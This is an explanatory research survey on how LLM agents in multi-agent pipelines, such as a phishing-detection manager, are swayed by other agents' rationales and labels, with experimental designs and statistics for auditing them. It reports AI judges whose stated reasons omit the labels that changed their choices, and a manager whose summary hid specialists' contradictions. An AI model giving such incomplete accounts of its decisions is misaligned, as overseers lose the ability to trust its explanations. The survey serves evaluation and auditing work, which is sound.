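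DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, is the clearest case of a receiver that rationales barely affect. When it served as verifier, false rationales changed the support judgment for only 2% to 8% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 75% to 77% for Alibaba's Qwen and 28% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhang and Wu suggest that R1 may work out the support directly from the evidence. If so, it would be protected from a careless specialist, but the specialist's reasons would explain almost nothing about its decision.

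### Messages that override a correct answer

Gong and colleagues studied a simpler handoff, in which one agent (the sender) drafts an answer with its reasoning and a second (the receiver) reviews the draft and gives the final answer. The sender was GPT-4o-mini in the main experiment, and the five receivers were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. The 750 tasks came from five benchmarks: HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, which overlap with Zhang and Wu's sources; DROP, which tests reading comprehension; and BIRD, which requires writing database queries.

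Each receiver worked with and without the evidence, and with and without the message. When the researchers hid the message, a neutral placeholder took its place. The value of the message is

τ(s) = accuracy with the message − accuracy without it

where s is whether the receiver has the evidence. The interaction between message and evidence is

Γ = τ(no evidence) − τ(with evidence)

For example, when GPT-4o-mini was the receiver on HotpotQA and couldn't see the evidence passages, the message raised its score from 33.1% to 67.4%, so τ was +34.3 points. When it could see them, the message lowered its score from 72.9% to 67.2%, so τ was −5.7 points. Γ, the difference between the two τ values, was therefore 40.0 points.

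Γ was positive in all 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark. Gong and colleagues say this isn't surprising, since a message that repeats the evidence is worth less to a receiver that already has it. When the receiver had the evidence, the average value of the message was close to zero (−0.6 points), because it corrected some answers and made others wrong.

An answer counted as spoiled if a receiver solved the task from the evidence alone in at least two of three runs but got it wrong when it also saw the message. Across the five receivers, 2,667 cases met the first condition, and 297 of those answers (11.1%) were spoiled. The rate ranged from 1 of 67 (1.5%) for GPT-4o-mini on 2Wiki to 24 of 75 (32%) for Kimi on BIRD.

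The 11.1% figure understates the danger of a false message, because the sender was right in many of the 2,667 cases. One control experiment used only HotpotQA questions that the sender got wrong and the receiver had answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer on 17 of 64 questions, DeepSeek on 10 of 64 and Kimi on 3 of 70. With the message hidden, the counts were 1, 1 and 0.

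Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the overridden answers, mostly from HotpotQA, and found that the receiver had copied the sender's wrong answer in 77 of them. A receiver that was merely confused by extra text would have made a variety of mistakes, so copying is much better evidence of misplaced trust than acceptance is.

Several other explanations for the overrides failed. The override rate was about the same whether the prompt attributed the draft to a teammate, to an unverified tool or to nobody, and telling the receiver that the evidence took precedence didn't clearly help. Having the receiver answer before it saw the message didn't prevent overrides. A second look at the question wasn't enough to cause the damage either. When both versions of the prompt included a review step, GPT-4o-mini answered 34 of the HotpotQA questions where the sender was wrong correctly only without the message,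 and 5 correctly only with it. More lenient scoring of yes-or-no answers removed some of the overrides but not all.

### Reversing the conclusion

In another experiment, a separate model rewrote each message to argue for a different conclusion, keeping roughly two thirds of the words. It corrected wrong messages and corrupted right ones. The receiver had the evidence throughout. The scores below are out of 100 and measure how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one.

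| Questions | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, sender wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |
| MuSiQue, sender right | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |
| HotpotQA, sender wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA, sender right | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |

When the sender had been right, the receiver did worse with a corrupted version of its message than with no message. But the corruption changed both the reasons and the conclusion, so either change could have caused this.

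Gong and colleagues tested a smaller edit that changed only the final-answer line and at most one sentence stating the conclusion, leaving the reasoning intact. Across three receivers and three benchmarks, they found a significant effect in four of the nine combinations. GPT-4o-mini switched from right to wrong on 12 of 48 MuSiQue questions and 9 of 81 HotpotQA questions, and DeepSeek did so on 13 of 51 and 10 of 80. Kimi rarely switched, and on BIRD the three receivers together switched only once in 113 cases. When a receiver did switch, it adopted a conclusion that most of the message still contradicted. A manager could likewise adopt a specialist's label even when the specialist's own reasoning supports a different one.

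Gong and colleagues attribute the result on BIRD to its highly structured evidence. That explanation doesn't fit well with their main experiment, in which every receiver had its highest override rate on BIRD. The tasks in the edited version may have been easier, since it used only those that both the sender and the receiver had got right. It may also be that a wrong query persuades a receiver only when the accompanying analysis is wrong too.

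The reasons mattered in at least some cases. When Kimi was the sender, its messages on 87 MuSiQue questions reached the wrong conclusion but still raised the receiver's score by 10.5 points on average. They lowered it by 22.8 points on the 18 questions that the receiver could solve alone and raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. Since the conclusions were wrong, the help must have come from Kimi's reasoning, which contained the correct answer on 86% of the 22 questions where a message helped.

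### Reasoning step by step before answering

Requiring receivers to reason step by step did not reliably help them detect the conflict with the evidence on HotpotQA. The override rate changed by no more than two points for three of the four receivers tested and rose from 15% to 32% for GPT-5.4, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning worked much better against conflicts that the researchers had planted, where DeepSeek's override rate fell from 45% to 9%. Natural mistakes may be harder to catch because whatever misled the sender can also mislead the receiver.

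Two annotators read the reasoning in 60 overrides by DeepSeek and Kimi. In nearly all of them, the receiver cited relevant evidence and then gave the sender's wrong answer. One question asked which of two film directors was from the United States. DeepSeek wrote that W. D. Richter was born in Connecticut and that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then picked Wayne Wang itself "for consistency". Another question asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. Without the sender's message, DeepSeek found the win of December 2010. With a message that gave the answer as March 2005, it quoted the passage about the 2005 match and left out the later one. The quotation was accurate, but nothing in the reasoning showed that the message had affected the answer.

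The receiver may also have settled on its answer before writing any reasoning. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents in a debate answer immediately after reading each other's messages. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answer changes in the debate already appeared in these immediate answers, compared with 22.3% in a control in which agents reconsidered without seeing any messages.

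### Why answers moved further in one study than in the other

Zhang and Wu conclude that rationales affect the support judgment more than the answer, while Gong and colleagues conclude that messages can override correct answers. On HotpotQA, which both studies used, false rationales changed 2% and 9% of the final answers in Zhang and Wu's study. In Gong and colleagues' study, wrong messages overrode 4% to 27% of the answers that receivers could get right alone.

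The most important difference is probably whether the proposed answer agreed with the false rationale. Zhang and Wu's verifier saw the original answer, which contradicted the false rationale. In Gong and colleagues' main experiment, the wrong reasons came with a wrong answer that agreed with them. When Zhang and Wu left out the proposed answer on their HotpotQA questions, the share of changed answers rose from 2% to 13% for entity swaps and from 9% to 22% for answer conflicts, which accounts for much of the gap between the two studies.

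The two studies also tested different kinds of errors. Zhang and Wu used a model to insert errors into finished rationales, whereas most of the errors in Gong and colleagues' study were the sender's own mistakes. The results with step-by-step reasoning suggest that inserted errors may be easier to resist.

A false rationale can also influence the receiver more on some tasks than on others. If the answer is a name in one of the passages, the receiver can find it again despite a false rationale. Many of the 2Wiki questions ask the model to compare two things, so there are few possible answers and a false rationale can easily change which one it picks. Zhang and Wu's answers changed most on 2Wiki, by up to 30%. On BIRD the receiver has to write a query, and the sender was wrong on 61% of the tasks, more than on any other benchmark.

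The choice of receiver can matter more than any of this. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical exam questions. When the model had the right answer and the sender had a wrong one, it kept its own answer 98% of the time without a message, 80% when it saw only the sender's answer, and 42% when it saw the sender's full reasoning. When the model was wrong and the sender was right, it corrected its mistake 7%, 39% and 80% of the time in the same three conditions. Instructions to verify the message in a structured way made the model keep more of its right answers but also more of its wrong ones. A low override rate may therefore only mean that a receiver seldom changes its answer.

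Finally, Zhang and Wu count any change of answer, over all questions, while Gong and colleagues count only changes from right to wrong, among questions that the receiver could solve alone. Given this difference, the results don't really conflict. The message's content affected most of the receivers to some extent, but hardly affected DeepSeek-R1.

### Used, ignored or trusted though false

For a phishing manager, an investigator can tell these cases apart by comparing three versions of the message. In the second invented email, the link specialist correctly reports that the address has two letters of the supplier's name swapped. The investigator runs the manager with this rationale, with no rationale, and with the false statement that the address matches the supplier's exactly. The email, the specialist's label and its confidence stay the same. Three different managers might give these probabilities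 of phishing:

| Manager | No rationale | True rationale | False rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rationale | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uses it after checking it against the email | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Trusts it even when it is false | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

The second and third managers look identical as long as the specialist makes no mistakes, so an investigator can distinguish them only by supplying a false rationale. The first and second give the same verdict in all three versions, and only the probability shows that the second reads what the specialist writes. A single email isn't enough to conclude that a manager ignores rationales, because the manager may have been able to reach its verdict from the text alone, without the link specialist. The test should include emails whose verdict depends on the link.

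A manager that sees only the specialists' messages, like PhishDebate's judge, can't check a rationale against the evidence. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, receivers depended far more on the message when they had no evidence, so such a manager is presumably easier to mislead than the receivers that had evidence.

### One sender instead of several specialists

Both experiments had a single sender and a single receiver. A manager usually reads several reports, and the others may contradict or support a false statement in one of them. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that, compared with peers who disagreed, peers who were all wrong changed many more right answers than peers who were all right changed wrong ones. Three specialists misled by the same trick in an email could therefore do more damage than either experiment suggests.

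The effect of one message can also depend on which others the manager receives. In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave five messages to a model that combined them, and then removed the messages one at a time. On one engineering problem, all five proposed answers were wrong, but one message contained a formula that led to the right answer. The model was right in 13 of 40 runs with all five messages and in none of 20 without the message containing the formula. When the researchers kept that message and removed a misleading one, the model was right in 19 of 20 runs.

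Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, altered the rationales given to a judge that read several candidate answers at once. They used 713 sets of candidates in which the correct answers were in the minority, and measured the probability that the judge would rank a correct candidate above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 by chance. Swapping the rationales between candidates lowered this probability by 0.173, to 0.482, so the judge was clearly sensitive to which rationale came with which answer. But its candidates all answered the same question, whereas a phishing manager receives one specialist's report on the link and another's on the headers. If the link specialist's rationale is false, the header specialist's report may not contain anything that could expose it.

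## Separating the effect of the rationale from that of the label and the evidence

Editing a rationale while keeping its label fixed can show that the rationale can affect the manager's verdict. It doesn't show how much the rationale contributes when a specialist sees different evidence, because the label and confidence may then change too. If an investigator replaces the link that has swapped letters with the supplier's real address, the link specialist will probably change its label to legitimate, and its confidence and rationale will also change. A manager that reads the email will see the new link as well. Any of these changes may lower the phishing probability, and neither leave-one-out nor the Shapley value can separate their effects.

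### Direct and indirect effects

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. Comparing women who take the pill with women who don't gives the total effect, which combines the two routes. Mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through an intermediate step, the mediator, from the effect that doesn't.

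For a manager that reads the email, the mediator is the link specialist's message. Write Y(x, m) for the manager's phishing probability when it sees link x and receives message m. Let x₀ be the original link and x₁ the harmless one, and let m₀ and m₁ be the messages that the specialist writes about them. Then

total effect = Y(x₁, m₁) − Y(x₀, m₀)

natural direct effect = Y(x₁, m₀) − Y(x₀, m₀)

natural indirect effect = Y(x₀, m₁) − Y(x₀, m₀)

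Here are invented results for one such manager:

| | Original message | New message |
|---|---|---|
| Manager sees the original link | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Manager sees the harmless link | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The total effect is −0.60, the direct effect −0.15 and the indirect effect −0.30. The direct and indirect effects sum to −0.45, and the remaining −0.15 appears only when both the link and the message change. Pearl shows that the two effects sum to the total in linear systems but need not in nonlinear ones, and there is no reason to expect an LLM to be linear.

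The investigator measures a natural direct effect by holding the message at what the specialist actually wrote about the original link. For a controlled direct effect, the investigator holds it at some other chosen value, which can change the answer. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only alongside aspirin. The drug has no direct effect when aspirin is held at zero, its level without treatment, but it does when aspirin is held at a normal dose. Similarly, a manager might inspect the link only when the specialist's message draws attention to it.

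Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because they require testing the same patient with and without the treatment. In an LLM pipeline, an investigator can store both messages and give the manager any combination of link and message, as often as needed.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought these definitions to language models to measure how much of an edit's effect on gender bias passed through a particular component of the model. The mediator can also be text. Zaman and Srivastava measured an indirect effect when they took reasoning written with a cue present and attached it to the same question without the cue.

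*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) comes closer to the design needed here. It studies an agent that decides whether to move a file after its history records whether the file is locked. The experiment used pairs of histories that differed in the lock, and gave the agent each history with the reasoning it had written for the other. When each history came with the reasoning written for that history, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. With the reasoning for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114. Nearly all of the history's effect on the action therefore passed through the written reasoning. This separates the effect of the text from that of the evidence, but the text included a conclusion and a plan as well as reasons, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

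### The four pairings

To separate a specialist's rationale from its label, the investigator has to combine the old and new versions of each:

1. Alter one view of the email realistically, for example by substituting the supplier's real address for the one with swapped letters.
2. Run the link specialist several times on each version and store its messages. Select emails on which the label changes.
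3. Run the other specialists once on the original email, and reuse their messages throughout.
4. Build four messages: old label with old rationale, old label with new rationale, new label with old rationale, and new label with new rationale. Keep each confidence with its label. Cut any sentence in a rationale that states the label.
5. Give each message to the manager, with everything else the same, and average the phishing probability over repeated runs.
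6. Do this first with the email hidden from the manager, then with the original email shown, and then with the altered email shown.

Rerunning the other specialists each time would mix their random variation with the effect of the link. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this problem in a simple artificial chain of four steps, where the first step has no influence on the outcome and the second, a retrieval, largely determines it. If every step after the altered one is rerun, altering the first step has the same average effect as altering the retrieval, because the retrieval is redrawn in both cases. Reusing stored messages avoids this. In a debate such as PhishDebate's, however, the link specialist can also influence the judge by persuading the other specialists, and reusing their stored messages removes that influence.

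The message should also keep its place in the prompt and its attribution to the link specialist. In the debate experiments by Batra and colleagues, presenting a peer's response, word for word, as the receiver's own earlier response shifted the receiver towards that response's answer by 0.75 to 1.30 logits in three models. (Logits measure probability on the log-odds scale, where 0 is an even chance and 1 is about 73%.) Moving the response to another position without changing its attribution had an effect of at most 0.03 logits.

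Suppose a manager that can't see the email gives these phishing probabilities:

| | Old rationale | New rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Old label (phishing) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| New label (legitimate) | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Write p(label, rationale) for these probabilities. The total fall is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and it divides as follows:

label alone = p(old, old) − p(new, old) = 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35

rationale alone = p(old, old) − p(old, new) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

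combination = 0.50 − 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.05

The combination exists because the new rationale lowers the probability by 0.10 with the old label but by 0.15 with the new one. Epidemiologists call this an interaction. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the standard expression for it, Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀, which is −0.05 here because the probability falls. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's scheme for reporting interactions separately from direct and indirect effects. The Shapley value would instead divide the 0.05 equally between the label and the rationale, so the interaction would no longer be visible.

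The size and even the sign of the combination depend on the scale. In logits, the new label alone produces a fall of 2.00, the new rationale alone 0.81, and both together 2.60. The combination is therefore about −0.20, meaning that the two changes together achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. If the system flags emails with a probability above 0.5, neither change alone alters the verdict, but both together do. The label then has the larger effect on the probability, but changing it isn't enough to clear the email. The investigator should publish the four probabilities as well as the percentages "due to" each part.

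The pairings are useful even when the total effect is zero, because the label and the rationale can have opposite effects that cancel. In Mahale's chain, the retrieval affects the outcome both directly and through a later step, and the two effects cancel exactly in about one run in ten. The same could happen if the link specialist changed its label to legitimate, which would lower the probability, but wrote a more alarming rationale, which would raise it. For example, the rationale might say that the address is correct but the supplier's site seems to have been hacked.

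### The nearest experiment with text messages

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested the four pairings with several specialists and one manager. Batra and colleagues ran the most similar test, on agents that debate the same question. They tested the receiving agent under four conditions: it saw its peers' full messages, only the line with the final answer, everything except that line, or no message. They measured how far each condition moved the agent from its previous answer towards the peer's.

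For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone moved the receiver by 0.59 logits, the reasoning alone by 1.31 and the full message by 1.95. Batra and colleagues calculate a reasoning share of 1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31), or 69%. For Google's Gemma-4-E4B, the share was 60%. On Qwen, the two separate effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the full message. Their sum fell 0.69 short of it on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and exceeded it by 0.43 on Gemma, so one can't assume that the effects of labels and reasons add.

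These shares probably overstate what the reasons contribute beyond the answer. Deleting the final-answer line doesn't remove the answer from the reasoning, since a calculation usually ends with its result and an argument for option B tends to mention B. Some of the 1.31 may therefore come from the receiver reading the answer there. This is why the procedure above cuts sentences that state the conclusion from the rationale. Even then, a manager can often infer the label, as it could infer "phishing" from "Two letters of the supplier's name are swapped".

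The setting also differs because each of Batra and colleagues' receivers had already answered the question and could work on it again, whereas a manager that sees only messages has no other access to the link. The manager might therefore rely more on the rationale, or it might just count labels.

### Pairs that contradict themselves

The design's main weakness is that in two of its four messages, the label and the rationale contradict each other. In one, the specialist labels the email legitimate but explains that the address imitates the supplier's. A manager would rarely receive such a message in ordinary use. It might treat the message as a malfunction and ignore the specialist, or follow whichever field it reads last. The calculation would then count the manager's reaction to the contradiction as an effect of the label or the rationale.

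Mahale discusses the same problem under the name "pin plausibility". In his chain, the later step copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time. To find the retrieval's direct effect, the investigator changes its result while holding the later step at its original value, which the system would then have produced only 10% of the time. An average over all runs hides this low figure, because in some runs redrawing the retrieval gives the same result as before, and the held value is then 90% likely. The average is 50% however faithfully the later step copies. Mahale therefore reports the cases separately and treats the estimate of the direct effect as a bound when the plausibility is low.

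For the link specialist, the investigator could count how often a rationale about swapped letters accompanies the label "legitimate" in several hundred runs. If it never does, combining the new label with the old rationale gives the manager a message that the system doesn't produce. The result still shows how the manager would respond to an edited message, which may matter if someone tampers with the messages, but it is weaker evidence about what influenced the verdict in an ordinary run.

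One can check whether the manager ignores contradictory messages by also running it with no message from the link specialist. If it ignores them, it should give roughly the same probability with either contradictory message as with none. Suppose it gives 0.65 with none. The invented results of 0.55 and 0.80 lie well to either side, so this manager didn't simply ignore the messages. Managers may well differ in how they treat such messages. When Gong and colleagues changed a message's conclusion but kept its reasoning, two of their receivers sometimes adopted the new conclusion and a third rarely did.

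An investigator can also avoid contradictions by comparing rationales that differ less. The link specialist will write somewhat different rationales each time it labels the same email phishing. One may mention the swapped letters and another only an unfamiliar domain. Giving the manager each rationale with the same label and confidence shows whether the choice of reasons affects its verdict, using only messages that the specialist really writes. The investigator needs more runs to detect an effect, though, because the differences are smaller.

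### Reacting to a rationale or using what is in it

Suppose a manager gives a phishing probability of 0.80 when the link specialist sends only a label and confidence, 0.92 when the specialist adds its rationale, and 0.90 when that rationale is replaced with one the specialist wrote for a different phishing email. Then 0.10 of the 0.12 increase comes from having a rationale for some phishing email, and only 0.02 from having the one written for this email. People sometimes treat a request more favourably because it comes with a reason, even a poor one, and a manager may have a similar tendency.

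Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, built an audit around this distinction. They studied agents that exchange latent messages, which consist of a model's internal numerical states and no text. Nobody can read such a message to see whether it is relevant, so they tested it by substitution. The receiver answered each question with no message, with the sender's message about that question, with messages of similar length about other questions, and with a message it had generated itself using the same amount of computation. With U for average accuracy, the effect of communication then divides exactly:

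U(own message) − U(none) = [U(other question's message) − U(none)] + [U(own message) − U(other question's message)]

The first bracket is the effect of receiving a message of the right kind, and the second is the effect of its specific content. The results for two sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems) are in percentage points:

| Model and task | Overall effect | Another question's message | Specific content |
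|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, the messages made almost no net difference to the smaller model because their content helped it almost as much as receiving a message harmed it. On MATH-500, the larger model gained 10 points from communication, and about 8 of those remained when the message concerned a different problem. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on information about the problem, though someone who saw only the 10 points would probably assume it did.

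The samples were small, between 40 and 100 questions, and several of the intervals include zero. One of these is the interval for the effect of the specific content on the larger model on MATH-500, so the data don't establish that the content contributed anything there. The smaller model's two opposing effects on GSM8K are better supported, since neither interval includes zero.

The self-generated message tests whether the information had to come from another agent. On GSM8K, the smaller model did no better with the sender's message than with its own (2 points worse, with an interval that includes zero). The phishing equivalent is to show the manager the link, have it write its own rationale, and compare its verdict with the one it gives when it reads the specialist's rationale. If the verdicts are the same, the content may matter without the specialist being necessary.

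Substituting a rationale from another email takes more care than substituting a latent message, because the manager can read the rationale. If it names a different supplier, the mismatch itself may affect the verdict. The substitute should come from the same specialist, have the same label and similar confidence and length, and contain no names that show it came from another email. It is best to average over several substitutes, as Zhang and Emu did with four for each question.

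Two simpler controls remain, harmless paraphrases and exact repeats, which Zhang and Wu also used. If a new rationale changes the verdict no more often than a paraphrase does, the new content probably isn't causing the changes.

### Testing whether the changes are more than chance

Many managers return only yes or no, so the investigator has to count verdicts over many emails. Suppose the investigator runs each of 200 emails twice, once with the old rationale and once with the new one, keeping the label the same. The manager flags 24 emails only with the old rationale and 6 only with the new one. It gives the other 170 the same verdict both times.

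McNemar's test is designed for such pairs. It ignores the 170 and asks whether the changes are evenly split between the two directions, as they should be if the rationale made no difference. With b and c for the two counts,

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 324 / 30 = 10.8

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and one of 10.8 or more about 0.1% of the time. Replacing the old rationale with the new one therefore made the manager less likely to flag an email. Comparing the two overall rates of flagged emails as if they came from separate groups would ignore that each email served as its own control.

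The test detects only a net shift in one direction, so it can miss the effect of a rationale that changes many verdicts in both directions. When Zhang and Wu removed the rationales on MuSiQue, 15 judgments changed in one direction and 13 in the other. This was far more than in a plain rerun, but the test statistic was only 0.14. The investigator should therefore also compare the total number of changes with the number in repeated runs. Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, count gains and losses separately for a similar reason. On medical exam questions, they estimate that their small model's accuracy was 70.3% when it reconsidered without a message and 70.9% when it also saw another agent's full reasoning, even though that reasoning corrected many wrong answers and made many right ones wrong.

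Several runs of the same email are not independent cases, nor are twenty emails from the same fraud campaign. Li and colleagues had six sender-receiver pairs for each question, so they computed their intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping all the runs of a question together. An investigator can resample whole emails or campaigns in the same way.

Showing that a rationale has no effect takes much more data, because a result that isn't statistically significant may only reflect too few emails. Zhang and Emu would have called an effect negligible only if its whole interval fell within one percentage point of zero, and none of the intervals they plot did. If 10% of phishing verdicts change, equally often in each direction, 200 emails give a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes roughly 3,800 emails. Most claims that a manager ignores rationales will therefore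 have to be more modest, for instance that any net effect on the share of flagged emails is smaller than five points.

### What each result allows one to say

The patterns below assume that differences are larger than those produced by paraphrasing or repeating runs. They concern only what influenced the manager's verdict. Even if a rationale clearly affects that verdict, it may not state what led the specialist to its label.

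| Result | What one can say |
|---|---|
| The new label moves the verdict, and the new rationale has an effect close to zero with a narrow interval | The manager relied on the label or confidence. The rationale shouldn't be offered as a reason for the verdict. |
| The new rationale moves the verdict under a fixed label, and rationales from other emails don't have the same effect as the original | The verdict depended on what this rationale contained. |
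| A rationale from another email works as well as the original | The manager responded to having a rationale. There is no sign that it used this one's content. |
| Neither the new label nor the new rationale changes the verdict alone, but both together do | The verdict depended on the message as a whole, and either old part was enough to keep it in place. |
| The rationale matters when the email is hidden but not when it is shown | The manager can use the rationale, but it didn't need it when it could read the evidence. |
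| Both contradictory messages give about the same result as no message | The manager may be discarding them, so the division between label and rationale is unreliable. The total effect still stands. |
| Nothing has a clear effect, and the intervals are wide | The test hasn't settled whether the rationale matters. |

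## Whether the manager's own explanation names what moved it

An investigator can use the four pairings to find out what influenced a manager's verdict, but the accounts clerk usually sees only the manager's explanation. The most direct evidence about such explanations comes from LLM judges, which compare texts and give a reason for their choice. Their reasons often leave out something that demonstrably changed the choice, so we can't assume that a manager's explanation includes what influenced its verdict.

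### Influences besides the reasons

A manager could reach its verdict in several ways that have little to do with what the specialists' reasons say:

| Possible influence | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Count of labels | Two of three specialists say phishing | Add a report that contains only a label |
| Title | The manager trusts a "senior fraud analyst" over a "link checker" | Swap the titles |
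| Stated confidence | A confidence of 0.95 outweighs one of 0.70 | Change the number |
| Order | The last report counts most | Shuffle the reports |
| The manager's prior view | It repeats the verdict it gave in an earlier round | Remove the earlier verdict from the prompt |

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested how an asserted verdict affects LLM judges that check other agents' work. A note claiming that a certain kind of failure was present moved the judges far more than a note asking them to check for it. The effect was largest when the claim supposedly came from a domain expert and smallest when it came from an earlier LLM judge. It also grew as the wording went from "might" to "definitely". Naming a source that claimed nothing had about the same effect as a placebo note of the same length. An expert title may therefore matter mainly when it comes with a firm claim, such as a specialist's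 label.

Order may matter less, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a DeepSeek model declared a tie in all 1,600 comparisons that tested position alone in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026). A manager's own prior view could matter more. The debating agents in Batra and colleagues' experiments moved further towards an answer when it appeared as their own earlier response. Reasons can also sway a judge by sounding right. When *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed, ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

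Suppose the manager explains its verdict on the second invented email like this: "The email asks for payment today into a new account, the link swaps two letters of the supplier's name, and the headers are slightly odd. Taken together, these signs indicate phishing." All three observations are true, but the manager could have written the same text after counting labels, following the most confident specialist, or repeating its earlier verdict. A summary that covers more of the rationales reveals less about which of them mattered. "Taken together" also suggests that all three observations contributed, which is false if the link alone determined the verdict.

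### How often judges mention the labels that swayed them

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers to questions from Reddit. When the first answer was labeled as written by an expert and the second as coming from an unknown source, GPT-4o chose the first 62% of the time. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first 44% of the time. GPT-4o never mentioned the labels in its explanations.

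Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six models, with 100 pairs of Reddit answers and 100 pairs of short stories. They added labels giving the source, the date, or the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and gave its choice followed by a brief reason. These are the results for two of the story labels. The shift is how much more often, in percentage points, the judge chose the first story when it had the favoured label than when the second story did.

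| Judge | Shift towards "2025" over "1950" | Reasons that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" over "uneducated" | Reasons that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

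Unlike the acknowledgement rate in the cue test, these percentages cover all the reasons, including those for choices that the labels didn't change. This makes no difference where the figure is zero. Swapping the dates changed Claude 3 Haiku's choice on at least 71 of the 100 pairs, and none of its reasons mentioned a date. Education appeared in 26 of Qwen's 200 reasons. Qwen's choice changed on at least 74 pairs, so even if each of the 26 reasons came from a different one of those pairs, at least 48 of the changed choices came with no mention of education.

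The same judge can mention such cues much more often on another task. On the Reddit answers, Qwen mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons and the author's education in 76%. It also mentioned ethnicity in 46%, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. So a judge can also name something that had hardly any effect. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* similarly distinguishes noticing a cue from using it, because some judges mentioned an answer's citations even when they declared a tie.

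These judges are old by the standards of 2026. The prompt for the Reddit answers listed correctness and clarity as things to consider, so the judges may have left out the labels because they weren't among the criteria. But a manager's prompt also tends to list what the manager should weigh, and its explanation may leave out everything else for the same reason.

Newer models still respond to such cues. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, GPT-5.5, when simply asked for a preference, scored full answers with citations 98 out of 100 and full answers without them 67. Judges that preferred cited answers described them as better supported, more traceable or easier to verify. These reasons reflect the cue but present it as a merit of the answer. A reader can't tell from them whether the judge checked the citations or only noticed that there were some.

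### What MedAgentAudit found in transcripts

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for signs of such influences in the transcripts of medical systems. Their audit, MedAgentAudit, covers six architectures. In five of them, one agent combines the others' opinions into an answer, and the sixth takes a vote weighted by confidence. Zhu and colleagues ran each architecture on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with four LLMs per dataset, which makes 14,400 cases. Another LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts at set points and looked for ten kinds of failure. Three of them concern how a manager combines opinions:

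| Failure | Share of audited cases | Flags that experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Authority bias: the manager relies on an agent's role or style of writing instead of checking the evidence | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| Contradiction neglect: the manager ignores that the agents' reasons are incompatible | 5.48% | 17 of 20 |
| Minority suppression: a wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |

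Medical experts checked the auditor on 400 instances, half of which it had flagged as failures. Its F1 score averaged 0.845 (1 is perfect) but was 0.788 for authority bias. The experts rejected 7 of the 20 authority-bias flags they reviewed and found no cases the auditor had missed. If the same share of authority-bias flags were wrong in the full audit, authority bias would affect roughly 19% of cases instead of 29%. The experts' judgments are also uncertain, because they agreed only moderately with each other about authority bias.

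The figure for minority suppression is a share of all audited cases, including those in which no minority was right, so it is a poor measure of how often a correct minority loses when there is one.

Some of the manager's summaries in the transcripts hide disagreement. In one case, three specialists chose the same answer but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The manager described the differences as variations in terminology. A doctor who read only the summary would have seen three specialists in agreement, although at least one of them must have used the wrong rule.

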